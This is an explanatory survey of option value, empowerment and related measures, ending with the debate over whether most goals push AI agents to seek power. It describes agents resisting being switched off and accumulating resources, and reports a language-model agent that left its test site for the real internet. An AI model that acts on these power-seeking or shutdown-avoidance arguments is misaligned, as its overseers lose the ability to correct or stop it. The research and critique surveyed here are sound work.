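Suppose a student can study, with $u=10$ and $v=0$, or play a game, with $u=4$ and $v=5$. Studying has the higher sum, so the student resists the game, but the menu is worth only $10-5=5$. If the game's temptation value is 8, the student gives in and the menu is worth $12-8=4$. If studying is the only option, the menu is worth 10. So the game can make the student worse off even when they don't play it.

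An open option can also harm its holder because of how other people respond to it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Suppose a firm would earn 10 if it had a market to itself, but two firms sharing the market would lose 5 each. The first firm has a factory it can sell without loss. If a rival enters permanently, the first firm does best to sell the factory and leave, earning 0. The rival knows this, so it enters. If the first firm can't sell, it will stay, so the rival keeps out and the first firm earns 10 instead of 0. This works only if the rival knows, before deciding whether to enter, that the first firm can't leave. Otherwise the rival may enter and both firms lose 5.

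The third exception is the effort of choosing. Suppose an agent must decide in advance how many offers to examine, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and examining one costs 1. The best of nine offers is worth 90 on average, which leaves 81 after costs. The best of fifty is worth about 98, which leaves only about 48. A long list does no harm to an agent that knows to stop at nine, but it hurts one that feels obliged to examine every offer or has to pay to keep every option available.

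More options can also mislead an agent that trusts its estimates too much. Suppose it has one option it knows is worth 10 and ten others that are each worth 8, but it can estimate the value of those ten only with a typical error of 2. At least one of the ten will look better than 10 about 82 per cent of the time, and an agent that picks the highest estimate will then get 8 instead of 10. This resembles model exploitation in planning, and the remedy is to discount uncertain estimates before comparing them.

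None of this contradicts the definition of option value. The difference between the two terms can't be negative if the agent's preferences stay the same, nobody else reacts to its options, and choosing well takes no time or effort. A traveller on an empty road may come close to meeting all three conditions, but someone negotiating a salary or trying to give up smoking doesn't.

### The price of an exact answer

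To calculate option value exactly, an agent has to solve the whole decision tree, which means working out what it would do after everything it might learn and how well that would turn out. Solving the tree also identifies the best action, so the agent already knows what to do by the time it has the option value. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critic that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not something an analyst can estimate separately and feed into it.

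Finding the best policy for the factory isn't hard. If the price can change twice, the firm has three dates on which to build and 26 possible policies, and Siddiqui finds that only five are ever best, each for a different range of starting prices. At a starting price of 200, the second chance to wait raises the value of waiting only from 773 to about 783. With six dates there are about 210 billion policies, but backward induction involves only 21 situations, because a rise followed by a fall leads to the same price as a fall followed by a rise. If the decision also depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a rival has entered, there can be 22 million situations.

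Even when a decision tree is small enough to solve, the answer is only as accurate as the values assigned to its final outcomes. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, found few attempts to measure the quantity in practice. In one, a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, uncertainty about the forest's value justified preserving more of it, but this mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

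An agent that can't solve the tree has to use something easier to compute, such as the number of different situations it could still reach. That number doesn't reflect how much each situation is worth, so an agent that ranks its choices by it may order them quite differently than it would by their true option value.

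## Measuring how many options an agent has

An agent that doesn't know what goal it will have later can't calculate option value, because it has no payoffs to put into the formula. But it can measure how much of the state space it can still reach. Several such measures exist, differing mainly in how they treat chance and whether they count variety that the agent doesn't control.

### Counting reachable states

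The simplest measure is the number of states the agent can reach within a given number of steps. This is too crude when moves can fail or when some states are much further away than others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) instead defines the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If $\gamma$ is 1, this is the best available chance of ever arriving. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a state that the agent can certainly reach in ten steps counts as 0.35, and one it can never reach counts as 0.

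*Relative reachability* uses this to discourage a robot from doing lasting damage on the way to its goal. As *Low impact agency* (2023) explains, it compares the robot's current state $x$ with a baseline state $b$, such as the one the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The robot pays a penalty proportional to the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(b;s)-R(x;s),\,0\big).$$

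For example, a house with four rooms and one vase has eight states, since the robot can be in any room and the vase can be intact or broken. Breaking the vase makes four of the eight states permanently unreachable, so with $\gamma=1$ the average loss is 0.5. Every state has the same weight, so if the vase were a soap bubble, popping it would result in the same loss.

### Empowerment

In a random world, an agent may be able to end up in many places without being able to choose among them. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that takes this into account. *Empowerment* is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can convey to its own later observations. Engineers use the same quantity, called *channel capacity*, to describe how much a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the agent "sends" a sequence of actions $A$ and "receives"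 an observation $S$ at the end of it:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S)-H(S\mid A)\big],\qquad H(S)=-\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

The first term measures how varied the agent's observations can be, and the second measures how uncertain they remain once its actions are known. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

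If every action has exactly one outcome, the second term is zero. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that the measure is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart.

For example, an agent on a grid might be able to move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. Over two steps it has 25 possible action sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. In the open it can reach 13 cells: its own, the four next to it, and eight that are two steps away. Its empowerment is $\log_2 13\approx3.70$ bits. In a corner it can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits.

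Now suppose that on one journey in five, a gust of wind drops the agent in one of the 13 cells at random. The agent can still reach all 13, but its actions no longer fully determine where it ends up. The second term rises from 0 to 1.35 bits, and empowerment falls to 2.35 bits, about what the agent would have if it could choose reliably among five cells. If this happened on every journey, empowerment would be zero, even though the agent could still end up in any of the 13 cells.

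Klyubin and colleagues first tested empowerment in a 10-by-10 maze. Over five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Cells with high empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to every other cell, so looking only five steps ahead gave the agent some information about the whole maze. But according to Salge and colleagues, nobody knows how generally this holds. It can't hold if the world beyond the agent's planning horizon is very different from the part within it.

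### An agent that builds bridges

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put an empowerment-driven agent in a small world of blocks inspired by the computer game Minecraft. The agent had twelve actions, including walking, picking up a block and putting one down. To choose an action, it simulated each one followed by 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions, and counted the different places where those sequences ended. It then took the action with the highest count.

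In one experiment, a stream of deadly lava separated the agent from the larger part of its world. The agent usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the stream and crossed safely, although nobody had given it the goal of surviving or reaching the other side. Deadly actions scored badly because a dead agent couldn't move and so could reach only one place. Picking up a block scored well because some of the random sequences then included bridging the stream. In another experiment, lava gradually spread across the ground. In different runs, the agent built an island, dug tunnels, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench.

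The agent had two important advantages. It had a perfect model of its world, and its score counted only where it ended up, not how the blocks were arranged. If every arrangement had counted as a different state, the agent could have raised its score by moving blocks around on its own side of the stream.

A version of the agent that couldn't climb usually stayed on the surface, because it couldn't get back up after digging down. This version had a different problem, because its count still included the places underground. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called *sustainable empowerment*, which counts only states from which the agent can return.

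### Why fixed sequences understate empowerment

The bridge-building agent counted what it could achieve with fixed plans, a measure called *open-loop* empowerment. *Closed-loop* empowerment measures what an agent can achieve with policies, which let it respond to what it sees along the way. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected the two to differ little in most situations.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* describes a world in which they differ greatly (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016). A narrow corridor leads to an open square with cells arranged like a chessboard. On one colour, the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other, only up or down. Any other action sends it to a trap that is hard to escape. Even a correct move sometimes leaves the agent where it was.

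An agent can walk safely all over the square if it watches where it is, but if it follows a fixed sequence of actions, it soon loses track of which colour it is on and falls into the trap. Open-loop empowerment in the square is therefore low and falls as the sequences get longer, so an agent that maximised it would stay in the corridor. With policies, the number of places the agent can choose among grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps, and the best place to be is the middle of the square. Gregor and colleagues compare this to walking through a city, which is safe for people who watch where they are going but dangerous if they decide every step in advance.

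They also compared the two in ordinary grids where random pushes moved the agent after each step.

| Grid | Steps | States the agent can reliably reach with fixed sequences | With policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 by 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

The figures are for trained agents, so they measure what each agent had learned to do. Gregor and colleagues consider this the right thing to measure, because an option is useless to an agent that can't learn to take it.

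### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, reached a similar idea from physics. They considered all the paths that a system might follow from its present state $X$ over a time $\tau$ if random disturbances kept pushing it around. The *causal path entropy* measures how varied these paths are:

$$S_c(X,\tau)=-k_B\int \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\ln \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

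The integral runs over all paths, and $k_B$ is a physical constant. They then added a force that pushes the system towards states with more varied futures:

$$F=T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau),$$

where $T_c$ sets the strength of the push.

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, the force moved a particle to the centre of a box. It also made a cart swing up a hanging pole and keep it balanced upright, from where the pole can easily move to any other angle. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in animals, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. In a puzzle about cooperation, two discs pushed down on two handles together, which brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that such forces might provide a general physical model of adaptive behaviour.

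Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula doesn't explain these results. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the system is. Every starting state then has the same path entropy, and the force is zero. Walls that absorbed the particle could change this by cutting some paths short, but the walls in the simulations were elastic. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might explain the two puzzles, though not the particle or the pole. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): "Causal Entropic Forces"*, added that the main equations had appeared in earlier work, and called the claim about maximising the diversity of future paths only partially true.

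It is also unclear what would produce such a force outside a simulation. Wissner-Gross and Freer added it to their simulations by hand, and a real cart has no access to its possible futures. They suggest that an agent could estimate the force by sampling futures from a learned model. The force would then be a decision rule, much like empowerment but without the term that subtracts randomness the agent can't control.

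### The maximum occupancy principle

An agent that maximises empowerment tries to have many options but has no reason to use them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents aim to act in varied ways for as long as possible. Under this *maximum occupancy principle*, the value of a state is

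$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is after that choice. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each matters.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V}$, where $V$ is the expected value of the next state. The value of a room that always offers five equally good actions is $\ln 5/(1-\gamma)$, or 16.1 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value is 6.9 for a room that always offers two, and 0 for a dead end, where the agent can only stay put. An agent with a door to each would enter the first room about 3,800 times as often as the second, and the second about 500 times as often as the dead end. An agent that acts as randomly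 as it can will therefore avoid dead ends almost every time.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. Each step used energy, and an agent that ran out could not move again. The occupancy agent wandered through all four rooms but headed straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, and one that moved at random soon starved. In another test, the agent was a mouse that lured a cat around an obstacle to get at the food behind it. The occupancy agent went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90 per cent of the time.

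An empowerment-driven agent in the four rooms shuttled between the middle of a room and the food. This looks less lifelike than the occupancy agent's wandering, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues count it against empowerment. But waiting in the middle of a room may be the better choice for an agent preparing for an unknown goal.

If $\beta$ is positive, the occupancy agent can also be drawn to noise. When the agent's movements in one room were random regardless of its actions, agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time there. They spent less time there if $\gamma$ was high, because a far-sighted agent takes into account that it can't reliably get food in such a room.

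Three simple situations, each with five actions and a single step, show how the measures differ. All figures except the number of cells are in bits.

| | Five moves to five different cells | Wind picks one of five cells, whatever the agent does | Five buttons that do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells where the agent may end up | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of the next state if the agent acts at random | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
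| Occupancy, actions only ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Occupancy, actions and states ($\alpha=\beta=1$) | 2.32 | 4.64 | 2.32 |

Only empowerment is zero in both of the situations where the agent has no influence.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the occupancy principle to agents that see only part of the state. These agents treat their beliefs about the rest as part of their own state. They switch between going for food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

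### Estimates for language-model agents

Counting states is harder when the agent acts by writing text, because two different sentences may describe the same situation. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) deal with this by training a neural network to give similar representations to descriptions with the same meaning. They then estimate how much an agent's action reveals about a randomly chosen later state.

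This measure uses the actions the agent actually takes, not the best possible way of choosing them. An agent that always did the same thing in a given situation would score zero, however many options it had. In the experiments, the agents had many different goals, so their actions varied.

Song and colleagues tested four language models on realistic websites. On three of the four task types, models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. In a version of one website where the agent had to find a hidden username and password, typing a valid password scored much higher on empowerment than typing an invalid one. The measure could therefore help detect when an agent gains access to something important, even if nobody has listed such events in advance.

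High empowerment did not always go with high reward. On the online shopping tasks, the two were unrelated, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than moving around the site. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had high empowerment but did badly on a copy of the discussion site Reddit. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it had left the test site for the real internet, where it could reach many pages unrelated to its task. In a customer-service test that every model nearly always failed, the smallest models had the highest empowerment because they invented invalid commands that produced a wide variety of error messages.

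### An argument for preserving options

The case for using such measures as a heuristic runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent often doesn't know what it will need later.
2. The more states it can still reach, the likelier it is that the one it needs will be among them.
3. Counting reachable states takes less computation than planning for every goal the agent might have.
4. So an agent with limited computation should prefer actions that keep more states within reach.

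*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that an AI system can get better at maximising utility by maximising its future options.

Agents usually know something about their future needs, though. Even a robot without a task will have to recharge. Suppose its charger is in the corner of a 10-by-10 grid and it will have two steps to reach whatever it needs next. Half the time this will be the charger, and otherwise it will be a cell picked at random from all 100. A robot waiting in the corner can reach 6 cells, including the charger, so it will succeed with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.06=0.53$. A robot in the middle can reach 13 cells but not the charger, so it will succeed with probability $0.5\times0.13=0.065$. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent driven by empowerment won't seek a goal in a place with few options.

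Some evidence suggests that preparation helps when the goal is unknown. Gregor and colleagues let agents practise controlling a four-room world before telling them where the reward was. These agents then learned to collect it considerably faster than agents that hadn't practised. This result supports learning to reach many states, which isn't quite the same as staying where many states are close.

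### When more states don't mean better preparation

If the agent is equally likely to need any of $N$ states and can reach $k$ of them, it has a $k/N$ chance of being able to reach the one it needs. The second premise is then true, but it can fail badly when some states matter more than others. A panel of ten light switches has 1,024 settings, and an agent that can flip one switch per step can produce any of them within ten steps. An agent walking across an open grid can reach only 221 cells in that many steps. If it only counts reachable states, the agent should stay beside the switches, even if it never matters which lights are on. Song and colleagues make a similar point about salary negotiations, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

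Option value doesn't have this problem. In Kreps's theorem, for instance, an option adds to the value of a menu only if the agent might come to like it best. A designer using the heuristic can reduce the problem by limiting what the agent's sensors report, as Salge and colleagues did when they counted only the agent's location. But choosing which sensors to include means guessing what will matter later, which the heuristic was meant to make unnecessary.

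Sensors can change the ranking of states in other ways too. An agent that can push a box has higher empowerment near it, but only if it can also see the box. If the agent's sensors record every action it has taken, all 25 two-step sequences on the grid lead to different observations. Empowerment is then 4.64 bits both in the open and in the corner, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

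The planning horizon matters just as much. With a horizon of one step, the centre of a locked three-by-three room scores the same as an open field, since the agent can reach five cells in either. With a horizon of 18 steps, an agent on an empty 10-by-10 grid can reach every cell from any starting point, so all positions score the same. A useful horizon lies in between, and an agent can't choose it well without some idea of how soon it will need to act.

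Taking the logarithm of the number of reachable states makes an agent more cautious. Suppose one action leads to a position with 64 reachable states half the time and to a dead end otherwise, while another always leads to a position with 16. The first averages 3 bits and the second 4, so an agent that maximises expected empowerment picks the second. But if the agent will need to reach just one state, and every state is equally likely to be the one it needs, the first action gives it about twice the chance of success, because the average number of reachable states is 32.5 instead of 16. The extra caution makes more sense for an agent that will have many goals one after another, since a dead end would make it fail at all of them.

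### Whether counting is cheaper than planning

Counting options exactly can take a lot of computation. With 12 actions and 15 steps, the block-world agent had about $1.5\times10^{16}$ possible sequences. Merging sequences that lead to the same state greatly reduces the work when there are few states. On an open grid, an agent can follow 30 billion different 15-step sequences but reach only 481 cells.

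Counting reachable states exactly is at least as hard as planning when a short description of facts and actions generates an enormous number of states. To find out whether a goal is reachable, a programmer could add an action that is possible only in a goal state and makes a new fact true, then count the reachable states with and without that action. The count is higher with the action exactly when the agent can reach the goal. Anyone who could count quickly could therefore solve classical planning problems quickly, and these are PSPACE-complete.

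Rough counts take much less computation, and one count serves every goal. For the block-world agent, 1,000 samples were enough for each action it considered. But sampling tends to miss states that are hard to reach. If one random sequence in 10,000 leads to a certain state, 1,000 samples have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Salge and colleagues see this as a benefit, because it is harder to lose access to a state that many sequences lead to. It is a drawback when the agent will need a state that only a careful plan can reach.

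A rough count also requires a model of what the agent's actions do. In a region the agent has barely explored, its actions may seem to have random effects, so it estimates its empowerment there as low and stays away. Salge and colleagues point out that it might do better to explore the region and improve its model. Gregor and colleagues had the same problem with their first algorithm, which discouraged the agent from entering new states because the agent hadn't yet learned to control them.

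Keeping more states within reach isn't always better for an agent, even with a good count of them, because it can take time, use up money or slow progress towards a goal the agent already has. Someone has to decide how much a bit is worth before comparing a number of bits with a day's delay. Turner and colleagues' measure POWER avoids this by averaging a state's value over a distribution of possible goals, though someone then has to choose the distribution.

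An agent can also gain options in ways that leave other agents with fewer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* predicts that an agent that maximises utility will increase its own options and reduce its competitors'. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that reducing others' options often backfires over long horizons, because agents that cooperate can reach more states together than any of them could alone. They propose ways to study the idea but report no experiments. Their argument seems to depend on the agents continuing to need each other, and an agent strong enough to manage alone would have less reason to protect others' options.

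## Whether most goals favour keeping options open

Being able to reach many states is useful to an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want. Agents that know exactly what they want may also tend to end up where they have many options, because more goals can be met there. If so, someone could predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

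A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, such as improving themselves, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012) stated the general idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*: sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals. The usual examples are staying alive, keeping one's present goals, gaining knowledge and acquiring resources. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that calculates digits of π both stop working towards their goals when someone switches them off, and both could probably use more electricity to pursue those goals.

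### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. They use a Markov decision process in which each state $s$ has a reward $R(s)$, and define

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can get starting from $s$ if its reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that a perfect planner would get from the next step onward, averaged over the goals it might have. Unlike empowerment, it depends on what happens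 along the way as well as where the agent ends up.

Suppose an agent stands between two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to a lobby with one room beyond it, and the right door to a lobby with three. The agent stays forever in whichever room it enters. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. From the left lobby, the agent can get only one room's reward, which averages 1/2. From the right lobby, it can choose the best of three, which averages 3/4. These averages are the two lobbies' POWER.

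If the agent discounts the future very little, the rewards in the lobbies hardly matter, and going right is better unless the left room has the highest reward of the four. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so right is the better choice in three cases out of four. The same is true for any other distribution if the rewards are independent, identically distributed and never tied.

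### What "most" means

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't require rewards to be random. Suppose the four rooms have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 1 in some order. The 10 is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements. Turner and colleagues use this kind of count to define "most". They say a claim holds for most reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, it is true for at least half of the rearrangements, so "most" can include exactly half.

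Their theorem about POWER compares the futures available from two states, where a future is a record of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. One state's futures contain a *copy* of another's if swapping some pairs of states turns all of the second state's futures into futures of the first. In the example, swapping the two lobbies, and the left room with one of the right-hand rooms, turns the left lobby's only future into one of the right lobby's three. By the theorem, if one state's futures contain a copy of a second state's, the first has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions, at every discount rate. This is because the swap turns every arrangement of rewards that favours the second state into a different one that favours the first, so the arrangements favouring the second can't outnumber those favouring the first.

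A separate theorem compares two actions. Suppose the futures after the first action contain a copy of the futures after the second, and the agent can reach each set of futures only by taking the corresponding action now. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements as the second.

This has to be proved separately because moving to a state with more POWER isn't always the best choice, even for most goals. For example, suppose a driver must go to one of three towns and already knows which. A motorway junction gives access to all three, while a country road leads to a village with access to only two. The junction has more POWER if the driver discounts future rewards only slightly, but the route from it to those two towns passes through the same village, so the country road is better for two of the three goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which the action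 leading to more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3.

We also can't tell from either theorem what an agent with a particular goal will do. If the left room has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the agent should go left, however many rooms there are on the right.

### Being switched off

Turner and colleagues apply the same kind of counting to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For such agents, only the states or cycles they can end up in matter. Being switched off is often a single permanent state in the model, so if there are several alternatives, most reward functions make one of them optimal instead. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught leads to one final screen, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. With 1,000 alternatives and independent random rewards, being switched off would be best only 1 time in 1,001.

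Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that agents that discount future rewards very little tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

### Whether goals are anything like random

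An agent acts on the goal it has, so counting how many rearrangements of that goal favour an action doesn't show how likely the agent is to take it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of someone who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers rearranges the goal into another possible set of values, but not necessarily one the person could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

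Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, which makes some arrangements more likely than others, but reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it depends on how designers and training produce goals, which the theorems don't model. Counting rearrangements gives a reasonable starting guess about an agent whose origin is unknown. The count should matter less as an observer learns more about how the agent got its goals.

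The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it moves around doing harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either designers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

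This happens in the two-door example if the modeller divides the left room into nine that differ only in their wallpaper and again gives every room an independent reward. Left then becomes the better choice in nine cases out of twelve. A defender can plausibly answer that goals rarely depend on wallpaper and often depend on whether a factory gets built, but this answer relies on knowledge of which differences agents are likely to care about. Similar outcomes usually have similar value, and a method that treats every state's reward as independent ignores this.

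### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. Gallow draws the value of each possible world independently from a symmetric distribution with the same average for every world. In a single decision between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even when the decision is whether to acquire resources.

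A bias towards keeping options open appears when decisions come in sequence. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and their values are independent and identically distributed, the first is the best only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. She is also biased towards keeping her present desires, for a similar reason. If she keeps them, she can choose between two outcomes later, but if she changes them, she is certain to get a third. The best of the three is among the first two with probability 2/3. However, Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

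Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with one certain result could be very good or very bad according to Sia's desires, while the value of an action with many possible results is an average over them, so that action is less likely to be the best of several. The two biases can conflict, because a choice that leads to many later choices may also be less predictable. In reply to a commenter, Gallow admits having no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case.

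Favouring more later choices can also lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Gallow points out that if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play, because playing leads to many possible plans and the safe option to only one. The example depends on treating every sequence of choices as an outcome she might value for itself, and few real agents are like that. But it is still a fair criticism of the argument from random desires, because that argument doesn't allow us to rule such agents out.

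### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis without assuming that rewards are independent. The agent maximises expected utility, and Tarsney assumes only that each utility function is as likely as any rearrangement of it, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. From each position, the agent can bring about a set of probability distributions over outcomes, called *lotteries*.

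If one position offers every lottery that another does, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the set of lotteries in every direction, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Free information never shrinks the set, for the same reason that option value is never negative.

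Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in these cases no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose, for example, that there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the rest. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the rest.

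| The agent's utilities | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to get the one good outcome. We can't say which position is more powerful, in a sense that predicts what an agent will choose, unless we know which kind of agent it is.

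The problem largely disappears for an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. That much power is close to the best possible position under every utility function, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless seeking it has serious drawbacks or they already expect to do well without it. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous.

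### Discounting

Turner and colleagues' theorem about optimal actions holds at every discount rate, but the majority it guarantees may be small. If the rewards for all the rooms and lobbies are independent and uniformly distributed, the right door is better in about 75 per cent of cases when $\gamma$ is 0.9, 68 per cent when it is 0.5, and 53 per cent when it is 0.1. The majority shrinks because a very impatient agent cares mostly about which lobby has the higher reward.

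Distance matters more. Suppose only the rooms have rewards and the three on the right are ten steps further away. The rewards on the right then arrive later, so the futures there no longer contain a copy of the left room's, and the theorem doesn't apply. Going right is still best in 68 per cent of cases if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but in fewer than one in a thousand if $\gamma$ is 0.5. Since gathering resources usually takes time before it brings any benefit, the argument that most goals favour it applies mainly to patient agents.

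### Keeping options is not the same as seizing control

Thorstad notes that statements of the thesis often conflate the claim that power is useful for many goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. Similarly, Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but isn't likely to try to become one, since the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments also need to explain what it means for something to "promote" a goal.

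The argument that AI could be catastrophic depends on the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish this. An agent might keep its options open to benefit people or save whales. Gallow notes that other agents tend to create more decisions to make, so eliminating people could also reduce an agent's options. And one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza together, and each has complete power over the order because the others would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping.

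Friends who want different toppings and refuse to give way can't all have the power to get their choice, and Tarsney expects that in such cases one person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'. The worry about AI is most serious in conflicts of this kind. If people want to switch a machine off and it wants to keep running, its power to continue is their lack of power to stop it. Even so, whether it would resist depends on how much it values what it would lose by being switched off, what it would have to give up to resist, and what else it cares about.

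The critics have shown that the theorems don't make catastrophe the expected result, but not that the risk is small. AI could be worrying even if most goals didn't favour seeking power. Tarsney observes that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow cautions that "more likely" can still mean very unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. To estimate a probability from a bias towards some choices, we need evidence about the goals that real systems acquire and the choices they will face.

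### Planning to plan better

Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and co-authors have proposed that all the familiar convergent goals are forms of a single goal, which is to have more and better planners working towards the present goal. An agent that can't reach its goal with one obvious action acts to put its future self in a better position to plan. Staying alive keeps a planner in existence, and keeping the same goal means that it continues to work towards that goal. Knowledge improves its predictions, and resources give it more actions to choose from. Someone who looks up from their phone while walking through a building does this on a small scale, because a moment later they will know where the door handle is.

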